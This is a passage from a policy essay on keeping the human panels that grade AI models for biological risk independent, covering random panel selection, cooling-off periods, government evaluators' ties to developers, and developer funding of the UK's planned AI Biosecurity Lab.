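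Letting someone other than the developer choose the panel probably does more for independence, since the choice of graders can determine a result even when everyone is honest. A government institute or a scientific society could draw names at random from a list of qualified people. The developer could object to a grader who works for a rival, and the organisers could exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. Random selection works only if the list is long enough, though, because drawing 12 graders from a list of 14 changes very little.

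Cooling-off periods address the risk that graders will favor a developer they hope to work for. People who had left a developer would have to wait, perhaps two years, before grading its models, and graders would have to wait before joining it. The rule would be hard on young researchers, for whom a developer may be the best employer in the field. It would also reduce the number of available graders. If 24 biologists could grade a certain kind of plan and half had recently worked for the developer, 12 would be left, just enough for one panel the size of Amazon's.

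Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees. The UK's AI Security Institute has £360 million of public money, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026). But government evaluators have other ties to developers. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter praised the UK institute for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who may still have friends or shares at those companies. Officials also move to developers. A former AI adviser to the prime minister now leads international affairs at Anthropic, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). Governments may also want to attract AI companies, which gives them a reason to avoid conflict with them. And where testing is voluntary, an institute needs the developer's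 goodwill to get early access to a model.

Non-profit evaluators need donors, so one funded by people who fear AI disasters may feel pressure to find danger, and one funded by developers may feel pressure not to.

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced in October 2026, will be a non-profit. The government will contribute £100 million, OpenAI £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The two developers could therefore supply two-thirds of the lab's announced resources. Their contributions are in kind, as Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI is giving computing power, model credits and model access, and Anthropic is giving credits, access and technical support.

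Support in this form can't pay a grader's salary, so the lab's staff would not depend on the two companies for their wages. But a lab that builds its research on donated models would lose a great deal if a company withdrew them. The Cabinet Office describes the lab as independent and promises a scientific advisory committee with members from academia, industry and the third sector. It has not yet announced the committee's members or any rules on conflicts of interest.

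The lab will first work on early detection of biological threats and on vaccines and treatments, so it does not yet need such rules for grading. If it later tests models for biological uplift, it will have to decide whether researchers who rely on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic may grade those companies' models.
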